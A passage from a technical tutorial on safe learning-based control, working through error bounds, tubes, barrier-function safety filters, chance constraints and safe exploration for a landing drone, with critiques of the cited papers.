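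Independence is harder to restore. At 100 records a second, 10,000 records cover 100 seconds of flight. If readings must be a second apart to be roughly independent, n is effectively 100, the sampling term rises from 0.16 to 1.6 N², and that term alone puts the bound above 8 N². An engineer could fly many short flights from random starting states and keep one random reading from each. Alternatively, the engineer could use a theorem for dependent data, which divides a log into well-separated blocks and counts each block as one sample.

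The proof of the second bound correctly starts from the largest error at any logged state, but then replaces it with an average. The model from earlier errs by 3 N in the 1% of the log with quick descents near the floor, and its root-mean-square error is 0.3 N. Using this average gives a limit of 0.9 N at a distance of 0.2 m/s. But the logged states nearest to a faster landing are those quick descents, so the error during the faster landing could be 3.6 N.

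The appendix has two notation errors that are easy to correct. It writes r ≤ R where the fit term needs a lower bound on r, and it defines the region around the data as the states close to *every* logged state instead of at least one.

The argument by distance survives all this. For any logged state x_i with measured force y_i,

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |y_i − f̂(x_i)| + ν + (L + L̂)·|x − x_i|

where ν is a limit on the measurement noise. The engineer evaluates the right side for every logged state and keeps the smallest result. The formula requires neither independent samples nor a density ratio, so it works for one continuous flight.

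Gaussian noise has no strict limit, but averaging reduces it. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, the average of 25 readings taken at nearly the same state has a standard deviation of 0.1 N, so ν = 0.3 N allows for three standard deviations. If the model's prediction differs from that average by 0.2 N, the bound at 1.2 m/s is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1 N.

The engineer doesn't need L̂ to bound the error at a single state, because they can compute the model's prediction there. If the prediction changes by 0.1 N between 1 and 1.2 m/s, using that change in place of L̂·d = 0.2 N lowers the bound to 1.0 N. L̂ is still useful for bounding the error over a whole region of states.

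The published experiments don't test either bound. Liu and colleagues call the proven limit hard to evaluate, so they set e_m from the predicted standard deviation. They justify this by assuming that the true force is a draw from the predicted Gaussian, which is close to assuming that the model is right. With β = 1, as in the landing simulation, their tail formula allows a failure probability of up to 61% at each state, so the summed bound for two states exceeds 100%.

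### Gaussian process bounds

*Gaussian process regression* is the usual alternative in learning-based control. It treats the unknown function as a random draw and uses a kernel's similarity scores to specify how strongly the function's values at two states are correlated. Conditioning on the logged data gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. As in robust regression, σ grows with distance from the data and then levels off.

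The randomness in this method expresses a prior belief, whereas the force on a drone follows one fixed law. A safety proof needs a bound for that law. The standard result has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

for all states at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Early versions of β were so large and hard to compute that engineers replaced them with a constant. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, gave a version that depends only on the log and a few constants. A closely related formula, which goes back to the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, is

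β = B + (s/τ)·√(ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2·ln(1/δ))

B is an upper limit on the kernel norm of f, which measures its size and roughness. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and τ is the noise level assumed in the regression. K is the matrix of similarity scores between all pairs of logged states, and the determinant grows as the logged data covers more distinct states.

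Suppose the log has 500 readings in five tight clusters of 100, so far apart that readings from different clusters have a similarity of zero. With s = τ = 0.5 N, B = 2 N and δ = 0.05, the square root is 6.0 and β is 8.0. Inside a cluster, σ is 0.05 N, so the bound is 0.4 N. Far from every cluster, σ is 1 N and the bound is 8 N, although the norm alone limits the force to 2 N.

The 2021 paper has a second formula for inputs that do not depend on earlier noise. Its noise term shrinks with distance from the data. In this example, the formula gives 1.3 N inside a cluster and 2 N far from all clusters, so it is better than the first formula for extrapolation but worse near the data.

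Unlike the average bound of Liu and colleagues, the first formula allows the engineer to choose each new input after seeing earlier results, which is necessary when a drone tries gradually faster landings. The formula's noise assumption can still fail, because errors in forces computed from filtered position data tend to persist from one record to the next.

The main objection is that B is hard to determine in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing the kernel norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. They also tested how often the bound fails without a valid β. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, drew noisy data from a quarter of the input range, and checked the bound over the whole range. With β = 2, a common choice, the true function violated the bound in 27% of cases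 on average.

They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only inputs that are safe according to its error bound, 10,000 times on one such function. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe input. With β set by the proper formula but using a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs did, although δ = 0.01 should limit the number to about 100. With the true norm, none did. But setting B very high makes the error bound so wide that the algorithm stops exploring.

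As with L, the data give only a lower bound on the RKHS norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) computes the norm of the smoothest function through the data on increasingly dense grids and extrapolates to zero grid spacing. The theory assumes that function values are exact, that the whole domain can be sampled safely, and that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. A simulator can meet these conditions, but a real drone making its first fast landings cannot.

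*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead overestimates the norm from data during exploration and proves safety with a stated probability. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable limit on the norm that is not overly cautious as an open problem. It mentions a practical remedy, multiplying the norm computed from the data by a safety factor, but how large that factor has to be remains open.

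In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) recommend keeping the Gaussian process to choose what to try next, but using a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise to decide whether trying it is safe. The repaired distance bound needs the same two assumptions.

For the landing drone, the repaired bound gives an e_m of 1.1 N if the descent stays below 1.2 m/s. At 2 m/s it gives 3.5 N, about a quarter of the drone's weight.

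## Turning an error bound into a safe controller

With a value for e_m, the engineer can design a controller that stays safe as long as the model's error never exceeds e_m. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the general problem. Starting from an allowed state, the controller must find commands within the actuators' limits that keep the state in the allowed set at all later times, whatever disturbance occurs within a known, bounded range. For the landing drone, the disturbance is the error of the force model. The engineer can use e_m to compute how far the landing may stray from the plan, or to correct unsafe commands during the flight. If they know only the spread of the errors, they can limit the probability of a crash instead.

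### A tube around the planned landing

A *tube* is a region around a planned trajectory that the real trajectory provably never leaves. Let h_p and v_p be the planned height and velocity. Liu and colleagues combine the errors in both into one number:

s = (v − v_p) + Λ·(h − h_p)

Λ sets how large a speed error the controller accepts in order to correct a height error. If the drone is 0.1 m too high and Λ is 2 per second, s is zero when the drone descends 0.2 m/s faster than planned. The controller commands the rotor force

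F = m·dv_r/dt + m·g − d̂ − K·s

where v_r = v_p − Λ·(h − h_p) is the velocity that makes s zero, and d̂ is the model's prediction of the residual force. The first three terms would produce the desired motion if the model were exact. The last term pushes back with K newtons for each 1 m/s of s. Substituting F into the equation of motion leaves

m·ds/dt = −K·s + (d − d̂)

The proof that s stays small uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that resembles energy. It is zero when the error is zero, positive otherwise, and the controller makes it fall. Liu and colleagues use m·s², whose rate of change is

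−2K·s² + 2s·(d − d̂) ≤ −2|s|·(K·|s| − e_m)

The right side is negative whenever |s| exceeds e_m/K, so |s| shrinks to e_m/K or less. The height error then settles within e_m/(K·Λ) and the speed error within 2e_m/K. Theorem 2 of the paper combines these into one limit on the distance between the real state and the planned one, equal to e_m times a gain. With several axes, the mass M, K and Λ are matrices, and

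gain = M_max/(K_min·M_min) · √((1/Λ_min)² + (1 + Λ_max/Λ_min)²)

where the subscripts denote the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

The example is a 1 kg drone, which weighs 9.8 N, with K = 5 N per m/s and Λ = 2 per second. The gain is 0.2 × √(0.25 + 4), or 0.41. The table shows what remains of the 1 m/s touchdown limit after subtracting the resulting tube. In the first three rows, e_m is two predicted standard deviations, with σ_0 = 1 N and θ_y = 10 as before. The last two rows use the repaired distance bound.

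| Source of e_m | e_m (N) | Tube (m/s) | Fastest planned touchdown (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ, lowest r on the landing is 1 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2σ, lowest r is 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2σ, lowest r is 0 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Distance bound, descent up to 1.2 m/s | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Distance bound, descent up to 2 m/s | 3.5 | 1.44 | None |

Height errors matter as well. In the second row, the drone can be 0.12 m lower than planned, so it can touch down when its planned height is still 0.12 m. The planned speed therefore has to fall to 0.52 m/s by that height.

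The gain is also conservative. For this controller, an exact calculation shows that a force error of up to 1 N can change the speed by at most 0.22 m/s, about half of what the theorem allows. The worst case is an error that pushes the drone up for a long time and then reverses 0.3 s before touchdown, when the controller is still pushing down to correct the earlier error. With the exact figure, the planned touchdown speed in the second row of the table could be 0.75 m/s.

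Theorem 2 describes where the error settles in the long run, but the drone may land before then. A landing that starts from a steady hover, exactly on plan, begins inside the tube and stays there. But if a gust leaves the drone falling 0.5 m/s too fast a tenth of a second before touchdown, about 0.23 m/s of that excess remains at touchdown, in addition to the error the tube allows.

### Keeping the drone where the bound holds

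The theorem takes e_m as the largest error over a bounded set of states and assumes the drone stays in that set. Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes σ only at the planned states, but the real drone visits other states, where the model may be less accurate.

An invariance argument can close this gap. The engineer picks a set of states, computes e_m over the whole set, and checks that the tube for that e_m around the planned trajectory lies well inside the set. A drone that starts in the tube then cannot leave the set, because it would first have to leave the tube while still inside the set, where the model's error is at most e_m and the drone therefore stays in the tube.

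This check can fail when the error bound rises too quickly with speed. The repaired distance bound is 0.5 N for descents up to 1 m/s and rises by 3 N for each further 1 m/s. If the set includes descents up to 1 m/s, the tube is 0.21 m/s wide, and the plan may descend at up to 0.79 m/s. Extending the set to 1.2 m/s raises e_m to 1.1 N and widens the tube to 0.45 m/s, so the plan may descend at only 0.75 m/s. The permitted plan becomes slower because each extra 1 m/s in the set adds 3 N to the error bound, which widens the tube by 1.24 m/s. Extrapolation helps only if the gain times the slope of the error bound is below one. With K = 10, the product is 0.62, and extending the set from 1 to 1.2 m/s raises the permitted plan from 0.90 to 0.97 m/s.

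A larger K is therefore attractive, but delay limits how large K can be. With K = 5, the control loop becomes unstable if about 0.19 s pass between a measurement and the resulting thrust. K = 50 would make the tube ten times narrower, but the loop would then become unstable at a delay of only 0.03 s, which sensor filters and motors could easily introduce. Even a delay too short to cause instability weakens the guarantee. If the commanded thrust is changing by 20 N per second, a delay of 0.05 s makes it wrong by 1 N, and the engineer has to add this error to e_m.

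The Lyapunov argument holds only while the actuators can supply the force the controller commands. With K = 5, correcting errors inside the tube can take up to 1.8·e_m of extra force, so for an e_m of 1.1 N the plan has to leave about 2 N of thrust unused. Once the rotors reach their maximum, the term −K·s can no longer grow with s, and the proof no longer bounds the error. The argument also requires that the actuators can push in every direction in which the model can be wrong, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can push sideways.

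### A filter based on a barrier function

A tube belongs to one plan and one tracking law. If a pilot or a neural network chooses the commands, the engineer can instead add a safety filter, which changes a command only when necessary. The filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), here called b, that is non-negative at safe states. For the landing, one choice is

b = v + 1 + 2h

It allows a descent speed of 1 m/s at the floor and 2 m/s more for each metre of height, so 2 m/s at 0.5 m.

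Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the condition that a safe command has to meet. Let the true dynamics be dx/dt = f̂(x, u) + ε, where u is the command, f̂ includes the learned force, and the error ε has size at most e_m. Then

db/dt = ∇b·f̂(x, u) + ∇b·ε

The gradient ∇b lists how fast b changes with each state variable. The worst error points directly against it and lowers db/dt by |∇b|·e_m, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The filter therefore accepts only commands with

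∇b·f̂(x, u) + α·b ≥ |∇b|·e_m

Every such command keeps db/dt at or above −α·b, whatever the error. As b approaches zero it can fall only ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative. A larger α lets the drone approach the limit faster. From the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to the command it received:

minimise |u − u_wanted|² subject to the condition above and the actuator limits

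This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, provided the model is linear in the command.

A similar condition makes a Lyapunov function V shrink at a rate c despite the error:

∇V·f̂(x, u) + c·V ≤ −|∇V|·e_m

Close to the target this becomes impractical. To rule out any drift, the command has to push towards the target with at least e_m on both sides, so it jumps by at least 2e_m whenever the state crosses the target. Tracking controllers usually avoid this chatter by allowing a small remaining error, as the tube does.

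For the 1 kg drone, the force error acts only on the acceleration, so only the slope of b with speed matters. The margin is then e_m, where the general formula would give 2.24·e_m. The filter requires a rotor force of at least

F_min = m·(g − 2v − α·b) − d̂ + e_m

If the pilot asks for more than F_min, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it commands F_min.

Here the engineer can use a different e_m for each state, whereas the tube requires the largest e_m over the whole landing. As Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note, the bound only needs to hold along the trajectory the robot follows. But that trajectory depends on the filter, which depends on the bound.

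### When no command is admissible

Suppose the rotors can produce at most 15 N and the model predicts no residual force. At a height of 0.1 m and a descent speed of 1.2 m/s, b is zero and e_m is 1.1 N, so F_min is 9.8 + 2.4 + 1.1 = 13.3 N. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, b is still zero but e_m is 3.5 N, and F_min is 17.3 N, which is more than the rotors can produce, so no command satisfies the condition. The drone might still land safely, since 13.8 N would be enough if the model were exact, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

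A gentler barrier can restore the guarantee. With b = v + 1 + h, the drone may descend no faster than 1.5 m/s at a height of 0.5 m, where the distance bound is 2 N, and F_min falls to 13.3 N. The drone then has to brake earlier and land more slowly.

*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) computes a feasibility reserve, which is how much room the actuator limits leave for meeting the constraints at each state. In the example, the reserve would be 1.7 N at 1.2 m/s and −2.3 N at 2 m/s. A negative reserve means that no command satisfies all the constraints. Fikri simulated a linear model of a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 N·m and 16 combinations of model errors. The safety filter always found a safe command in these simulations, although the smallest reserve was only 0.007 N·m.

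Fikri also reduces the margin by estimating the disturbance during operation. If the disturbance changes by at most ω per second, the error of an estimator with gain λ_d is eventually at most ω/λ_d, plus a term for other model errors. For a force that changes by at most 5 N per second and a gain of 20 per second, ω/λ_d is 0.25 N. This method assumes a limit on how quickly the force changes over time, instead of a limit on how steeply it varies between states. The new assumption is hard to justify for a fast landing, because the drone crosses the strongest part of the ground effect in a fraction of a second.

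Uncertainty about the rotors makes safety harder to guarantee, because a stronger command also increases the possible error. If the rotors might deliver only 70% of the commanded force, guaranteeing 13.3 N takes a command of 19 N. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derive exact conditions for when a command can guarantee safety despite this kind of uncertainty. If some change in the command raises the predicted db/dt faster than it raises the uncertainty, a large enough command always works. Otherwise, there may be no command that works, however strong the actuators are. On a real robot, the command must also stay within the actuators' limits.

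The team tested its filter on a simulated car that had to keep 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The nominal model used half the car's true mass, and a filter based on it broke the rule after about 7 seconds. The team then collected data over seven runs with the new filter, stopping each run when no admissible command remained, which always happened before the car became unsafe. A drone in mid-descent could not simply stop like this. With 189 data points, the filter worked for the whole run.

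The drone needs a fallback for such a moment. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) notes that allowing small constraint violations does not by itself ensure a return to safety, and adds a separate optimization that steers the system back. It is better to rule the situation out beforehand. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues compute regions in which the filter always has an admissible command (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, 2026).

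Delay affects a filter even when its reserve is positive. Suppose the drone descends at 1.2 m/s and accelerates downward at 2 m/s². In 0.05 s it drops 0.06 m and gains 0.1 m/s, which with α = 5 per second raises F_min by 1.3 N. A command that was just sufficient when the state was measured is now 1.3 N too weak. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that if the filter has some margin, small errors of this sort can leave the original safe set intact, but with larger errors the filter can guarantee only a bigger set. If the force is still 1 N short once the margin is used up, b can drop to −1/(m·α) = −0.2, and the guaranteed maximum touchdown speed becomes 1.2 m/s.

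A safety filter can also degrade control, because it changes the feedback loop when it intervenes. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, show that this change can reduce the delay the loop tolerates, or even make the loop unstable, while the state remains in the safe set.

### A certified learning method

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a barrier filter with a model that a robot learns while it practises. The model is linear in the command, so the filter remains a quadratic program, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds to solve. The method sets the margin from recent prediction errors using adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it otherwise.

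The team ran 100 simulations of a cart balancing a pole and 100 of a quadrotor with a wrong nominal mass and unmodelled wind. A run counted as safe only if the robot never left the safe set during training.

| Method | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learning method without a filter | 0% | 0% |
| Filter without an error margin | 19% | 0% |
| Filter with an error margin | 100% | 98% |

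The margin clearly matters, but the certificate guarantees less than the results show. Its theorem covers only the probability of meeting the barrier condition at a single step. With a tolerated failure rate of 2% per step, the summed bound on failure reaches 100% after 50 steps, so it no longer gives a useful guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also object that adaptive conformal prediction generally does not give probabilistic guarantees for control.

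### Chance constraints

If the engineer has no hard limit on the error but knows its spread, they can require that the probability of breaking the safety rule stays below a chosen risk p. This is a *chance constraint*. Let the descent speed at touchdown have mean μ and standard deviation σ_v. The requirement then takes the form

μ + k·σ_v ≤ 1 m/s

where k depends on p and on what the engineer assumes about the distribution. For a Gaussian and a risk of 5%, k is 1.64.

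A larger k works for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Let X be the deviation from the mean. For any t > 0 and c ≥ 0, X can reach t only if (X + c)² reaches (t + c)². The average of (X + c)² is σ_v² + c², and a non-negative quantity reaches a given value with probability at most its average divided by that value. So

P(X ≥ t) ≤ (σ_v² + c²)/(t + c)²

The right side is smallest at c = σ_v²/t, where it equals σ_v²/(σ_v² + t²). Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives

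t = σ_v·√((1 − p)/p)

so k = √((1 − p)/p). No smaller factor covers every distribution. For example, at 5% risk, a speed that is 4.36 standard deviations too high in 5% of landings and 0.23 too low in the rest meets the limit exactly.

| Tolerated risk | k for a Gaussian | k for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

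The difference between the columns is the extra margin needed when the shape of the distribution is unknown. Suppose that the force error varies only in size from one landing to the next, with mean zero and the predicted standard deviation. With the gain of 0.41, σ_v is at most 0.09 m/s if r is 1, and the fastest planned touchdown at 5% risk is 0.85 m/s for a Gaussian and 0.61 m/s for any distribution. If r is 0.1, σ_v can be as high as 0.24 m/s. The fastest planned touchdown is then 0.61 m/s for a Gaussian, but no landing meets the 5% risk limit for every possible distribution. An intermediate assumption may be enough, such as that the distribution has a single peak, which gives a k of about 2.8 at 5% risk.

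*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* plans with the distribution-free factor k at 5% risk. The method divides this risk among the constraints, so with four constraints each gets 1.25%, and k rises from 4.36 to 8.9. For a Gaussian, the factor would rise from 1.64 to 2.24. The 5% limit also applies to each moment separately, so the total risk over a long flight can be much larger. Risk does not accumulate this way for a touchdown rule, because it applies only once.

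The "distribution-free" factor still depends on assumptions, because it uses the predicted mean and standard deviation. Where r is zero, that standard deviation is the σ_0 that the engineer chose. The planning method also treats the model's error as noise that changes from instant to instant, but a wrong force model tends to be wrong in the same direction for a while. After four seconds, such noise with unit intensity gives the speed of a 1 kg drone without feedback a standard deviation of 2 m/s, while a constant force error with a standard deviation of 1 N gives it one of 4 m/s.

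A barrier filter can also include a chance constraint. *DADEE* (2024) requires the mean of the barrier condition to exceed its standard deviation times a Gaussian factor. If the uncertainty is too large for any command to achieve this, the method only tries to keep the robot safe on average, so it drops the margin in the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

Planners commonly compute σ_v as if feedback could correct errors of any size, but saturated rotors leave large errors uncorrected, so fast touchdowns happen more often than the formula predicts. Saturated thrusters were one reason that planned trajectories led to collisions in simulations of the method above. The planner can reduce this risk by reserving thrust for feedback. Delay has a similar effect because errors grow for longer before the controller responds, so the planner has to include the real delay when it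 computes σ_v.

### Distributionally robust Lyapunov functions

Some errors come from constants that the engineer doesn't know exactly, such as the mass of a payload. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together from a few samples of these constants. They consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance R of the samples and require V to fall with probability at least 1 − p for all of them. When p is at most one divided by the number of samples, a sufficient condition is

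(R/p)·G + (largest dV/dt for any sample, plus a small safety term) ≤ 0

where G is the most that dV/dt can change per unit change in the constants. This condition also ensures that V falls for any constants within R/p of a sample. If the true distribution lies within distance R with probability 1 − q, the controller is stable with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q).

In a simulated test, the controller had to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. Training used five samples of mass and damping, with R = 0.01 and p = 0.1, and the test pendulum was heavier than any in the sampling range. The robust controller succeeded from all ten starting positions, while a controller trained on the average of the samples failed from all ten. The proof holds only if training satisfies the condition exactly at a dense set of states, and the number of states needed grows exponentially with the number of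 state variables.

When Long and colleagues lowered the torque limit from 15 to 9 N·m in the same test, training produced no valid certificate. Gravity exerts 9.8 N·m on the pendulum when it is horizontal, so the motor could no longer lift it directly. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm still got it upright by swinging it back and forth, but without a proof.

### Choosing a method

A tube suits a manoeuvre that the engineer can plan in advance, since it shows before take-off whether the landing is safe and how much thrust to reserve. A filter is better when someone else supplies the commands, or when the error bound varies so much between states that its largest value would rule out every plan. Chance constraints make sense when the engineer has evidence about the spread of the errors and can tolerate an occasional failure. For the last half metre above the floor, where one bad landing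 can destroy the drone, a hard bound is preferable if it still permits a landing.

An engineer can also plan with a tube and add a filter in case the drone leaves it. The filter must not change the tracking law's commands while the drone is inside the tube, or the proof that the drone stays there no longer applies. The filter can override those commands if the tube reaches the edge of the safe set, as it does when a planned touchdown uses the full 1 m/s allowance.

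## Collecting new data without crashing

A planned landing passes the checks of the last section only if the error bound is small at the speeds it uses, and the surest way to shrink the bound there is to collect data at those speeds. *Safe exploration* avoids this circularity through a series of flights, each slightly more aggressive than the last and each safe according to the model fitted to data from the earlier flights.

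### The loop

Liu and colleagues keep a finite pool of candidate trajectories and repeat five steps:

1. Predict the mean and standard deviation σ of the residual force at every state along each candidate (in the first round, those of the base distribution).
2. Set e_m for each candidate to β times the largest σ along it.
3. Compute the tube for that e_m, and discard the candidate if any trajectory inside the tube breaks the safety rule.
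4. Fly the surviving candidate with the lowest cost, which for the drone is the one that lands soonest.
5. Add the recorded states and forces to the training set, refit the model and start again.

In most covariate shift problems, the target distribution is fixed. Here it comes from the drone's next flight, which the engineer chooses, so the engineer can limit the shift by keeping candidate flights close to those the drone has already flown.

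For the landing drone, each candidate follows the height curve

h_p(t) = h_g + (1.5 − h_g)·(1 + C·t)·e^(−C·t)

where h_g is the final height and C sets the pace. With h_g above zero, the drone can practise the descent and stop short of the floor. With h_g = 0, the planned descent is fastest at a height of 1.1 m, where it reaches 0.55·C m/s, and it slows down from there. The plan starts with a downward acceleration of 1.5·C². Rotors that only push upwards cannot make a drone fall faster than gravity does, so C can be at most about 2.6, which gives a top speed of 1.4 m/s.

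The choice of β can determine whether exploration is gradual. For the 1 kg drone from the last section, with K = 5, Λ = 2 and σ_0 = 1 N, setting β = 2 makes e_m 2 N in the first round. The drone could then be 0.2 m lower than planned, and the plan must descend at no more than 0.18 m/s at that height. This allows C up to about 1.1, or a top speed of 0.6 m/s. With β = 1, even C = 2.5 passes the check, so the drone would attempt nearly the fastest landing in the pool on its first flight, before any force measurements had been taken.

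Later rounds depend on how the support ratio r falls off at the edge of the data. Suppose β = 2 and the first flight reached 0.6 m/s. A candidate that reaches 0.8 m/s passes through states with no data. If r were zero there, σ would still be 1 N, the candidate would fail the check as it did in the first round, and the loop would never advance. Kernel density estimation lets the loop advance because the kernel it places on each data point extends past the edge of the data. If r is 1 at 0.6 m/s and the kernels have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, r is about 0.14 at 0.8 m/s. With θ_y = 10, σ is then 0.52 N and e_m is 1.04 N, so the candidate passes.

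If the force changes by at most 2 N per 1 m/s, the repaired distance bound is 1.1 N at 0.2 m/s past the data, close to the loop's e_m of 1.04 N. If the limit were 5 N per 1 m/s, the bound would rise to 1.7 N, but e_m would not change. The width of the bumps is therefore an unstated assumption about how steeply the force can change, and the engineer should check it against a measured Lipschitz constant.

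### A pendulum in wind and a simulated landing

Liu and colleagues tested the loop in two simulations. In the first, a motor had to swing an inverted pendulum along the curve sin(t) while an unknown wind pushed on it. The angle had to stay below 1.5 radians in both directions, so the full swing of 1 radian left a margin of 0.5 radians for error. The candidates were scaled versions of this curve, C·sin(t) with C up to 1, and the loop ran the widest one that passed. The wind followed a quadratic drag law. The base distribution had mean 0 and variance 0.5, and β was 0.5.

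The second simulation was the drone landing, with a base distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1. In both tasks, the loop started with small values of C and moved to larger ones while staying within the safety rule. The pendulum's tracking error shrank from round to round, and the density ratio stayed bounded.

The team also ran the landing with Gaussian processes in place of robust regression, using two common kernels (the squared-exponential and the Matérn). Robust regression reached shorter landing times than every Gaussian process version. The paper attributes this to the kernels' poor fit to the ground effect, especially when the model predicts three force components at once, and says they were hard to tune.

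This comparison favours robust regression in two ways. The simulated ground effect came from a neural network, so a method that also uses one had an advantage it might not have in real air. The methods were also compared on landing time, which a method can shorten either with a more accurate model or by understating its error, since both allow it to fly faster. Separating these two effects would require counting how often each method's error exceeded its e_m, which the paper does not report.

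The loop's margins were thin because it uses β·σ in place of the proven error bound. If the errors followed the predicted Gaussian exactly, they would exceed β·σ at 62% of states for the pendulum and at 32% for the drone. The simulated flights still stayed safe, probably in part because the tube is wider than it needs to be. Errors that briefly exceed β·σ also do little harm if the controller has time to correct them. These simulations show that the loop can work with such settings, but the theorem did not guarantee its safety.

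### Planning flights for what they teach

The boldest safe landing is not always the most informative one. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* describes Info-SNOC (information-cost stochastic nonlinear optimal control), which includes the value of the data in the plan. It minimises

(1 − ρ)·(fuel use) − ρ·(sum of the predicted standard deviations along the path)

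subject to the chance constraints described earlier. With ρ = 0 the result is a fuel-saving trajectory. With ρ = 1 the plan seeks out states where the model is least certain. The method first solves the problem for ρ = 0 and uses the answer as the starting point for the information-seeking plan, because going straight to the second problem made the computation less stable.

The test simulated a 17 kg robot with eight thrusters that glides on a flat floor to imitate a spacecraft. An unknown friction force acted on the robot, which had 40 seconds to reach a goal without hitting a wall or a round obstacle 2.5 m in radius. Learning started with 40 data points from a small safe area and continued for 15 rounds. The design risk was 5%. In each round, the team also ran 1,000 trials without a safety filter and counted the collisions.

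| Trajectory | Collisions in 1,000 trials, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 227 | 107 |
| Fuel-saving | 51 | 38 |
| Nominal (planned from the known physics alone) | 699 | 563 |

Planning with the learned uncertainty clearly helped, since the nominal plan crashed in most trials. The drop from 227 to 107 is also far too large to be chance, though the drop from 51 to 38 could easily be.

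The information-seeking flights had about twice the design risk of 5%. That 5% is based on the spread of trajectories the model predicts, and the real robot departs from that prediction in two ways. First, the mean of the learned force is wrong, which shifts the whole path towards or away from an obstacle. Second, the thrusters may saturate where the predicted standard deviation is large. Both problems affect information-seeking plans most because these plans deliberately visit states with a large predicted standard deviation.

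The fuel-saving result doesn't confirm the risk calculation, even though its collision rate of 4% or 5% looks close to the design risk. The distribution-free factor keeps the planned mean at least 4.36 standard deviations from an obstacle. If the errors were Gaussian with the predicted spread, the robot would cross that distance at a given moment in about 1 in 150,000 trials. The observed rate therefore suggests that errors outside the model took up most of the margin.

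With a safety filter based on a control barrier function, the robot turned away from the obstacles and avoided collisions in the 20 trials shown in the paper. If the filter had no effect and the collision rate were 22.7%, the chance of 20 safe trials would be about 0.6%. But 20 safe trials are also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%, so they do not show that the filter met the 5% target. The filter also changes the data, because a flight that turns away early records nothing from the states it avoided, and these may be the ones the plan was meant to explore.

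Info-SNOC can also fail at the start, when it has so few data that the predicted spread may be too wide for any plan to meet the chance constraints. The paper suggests gathering more data in the initial safe area until a plan exists, or accepting a plan that ends only near the goal. Over the 15 rounds, the prediction variance fell from 0.01 to 0.003. The paper proves that the learned model converges to the best available one if its error bound holds at every round and the data grow without limit.

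### Staying where the data are dense

A controller can also avoid extrapolation altogether. The simplest way is to reject any command that leads to a state with low data density, but this can allow a command that leaves only low-density options later. In an invented example, a drone is descending quickly at a height of 0.5 m. The log contains many examples of continuing the descent from there, with a density of 0.3, and fewer of braking, with a density of 0.1. A minimum density of 0.05 allows both commands. But continuing soon brings the drone to a height from which every possible command leads to states with a density of 0.001 or less, whereas braking lets it keep the density above 0.1 indefinitely.

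Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density of a command with the lowest density the robot will have to pass through afterwards, assuming it acts as well as possible. For a state s_0, a command a_0 and a data density P, the model is

G(s_0, a_0) = min over later commands of the largest −log P(s_t, a_t) at any time t ≥ 0

In the example, continuing scores at least −log 0.001 and braking scores −log 0.1, so the same limit of 0.05 now allows only braking. G starts as −log P everywhere. Each update then sets G at every state and command to the larger of −log P and the lowest G available at the next state, and the updates repeat until nothing changes. If G is exact and at most −log c, some next command always keeps it there, so the robot can keep the data density at c or above forever.

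Planning further ahead does not solve the problem for a planner with an ordinary density limit. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a data set in which such a planner enters a trap just beyond the horizon, even with perfect models of the dynamics and the density.

In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control, the method earned more reward than a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between several models, or no limit. The hopping robot's behavior depended heavily on the threshold c. With a low threshold it fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its goal, and with a high one it stayed close to the data by standing still and made no progress.

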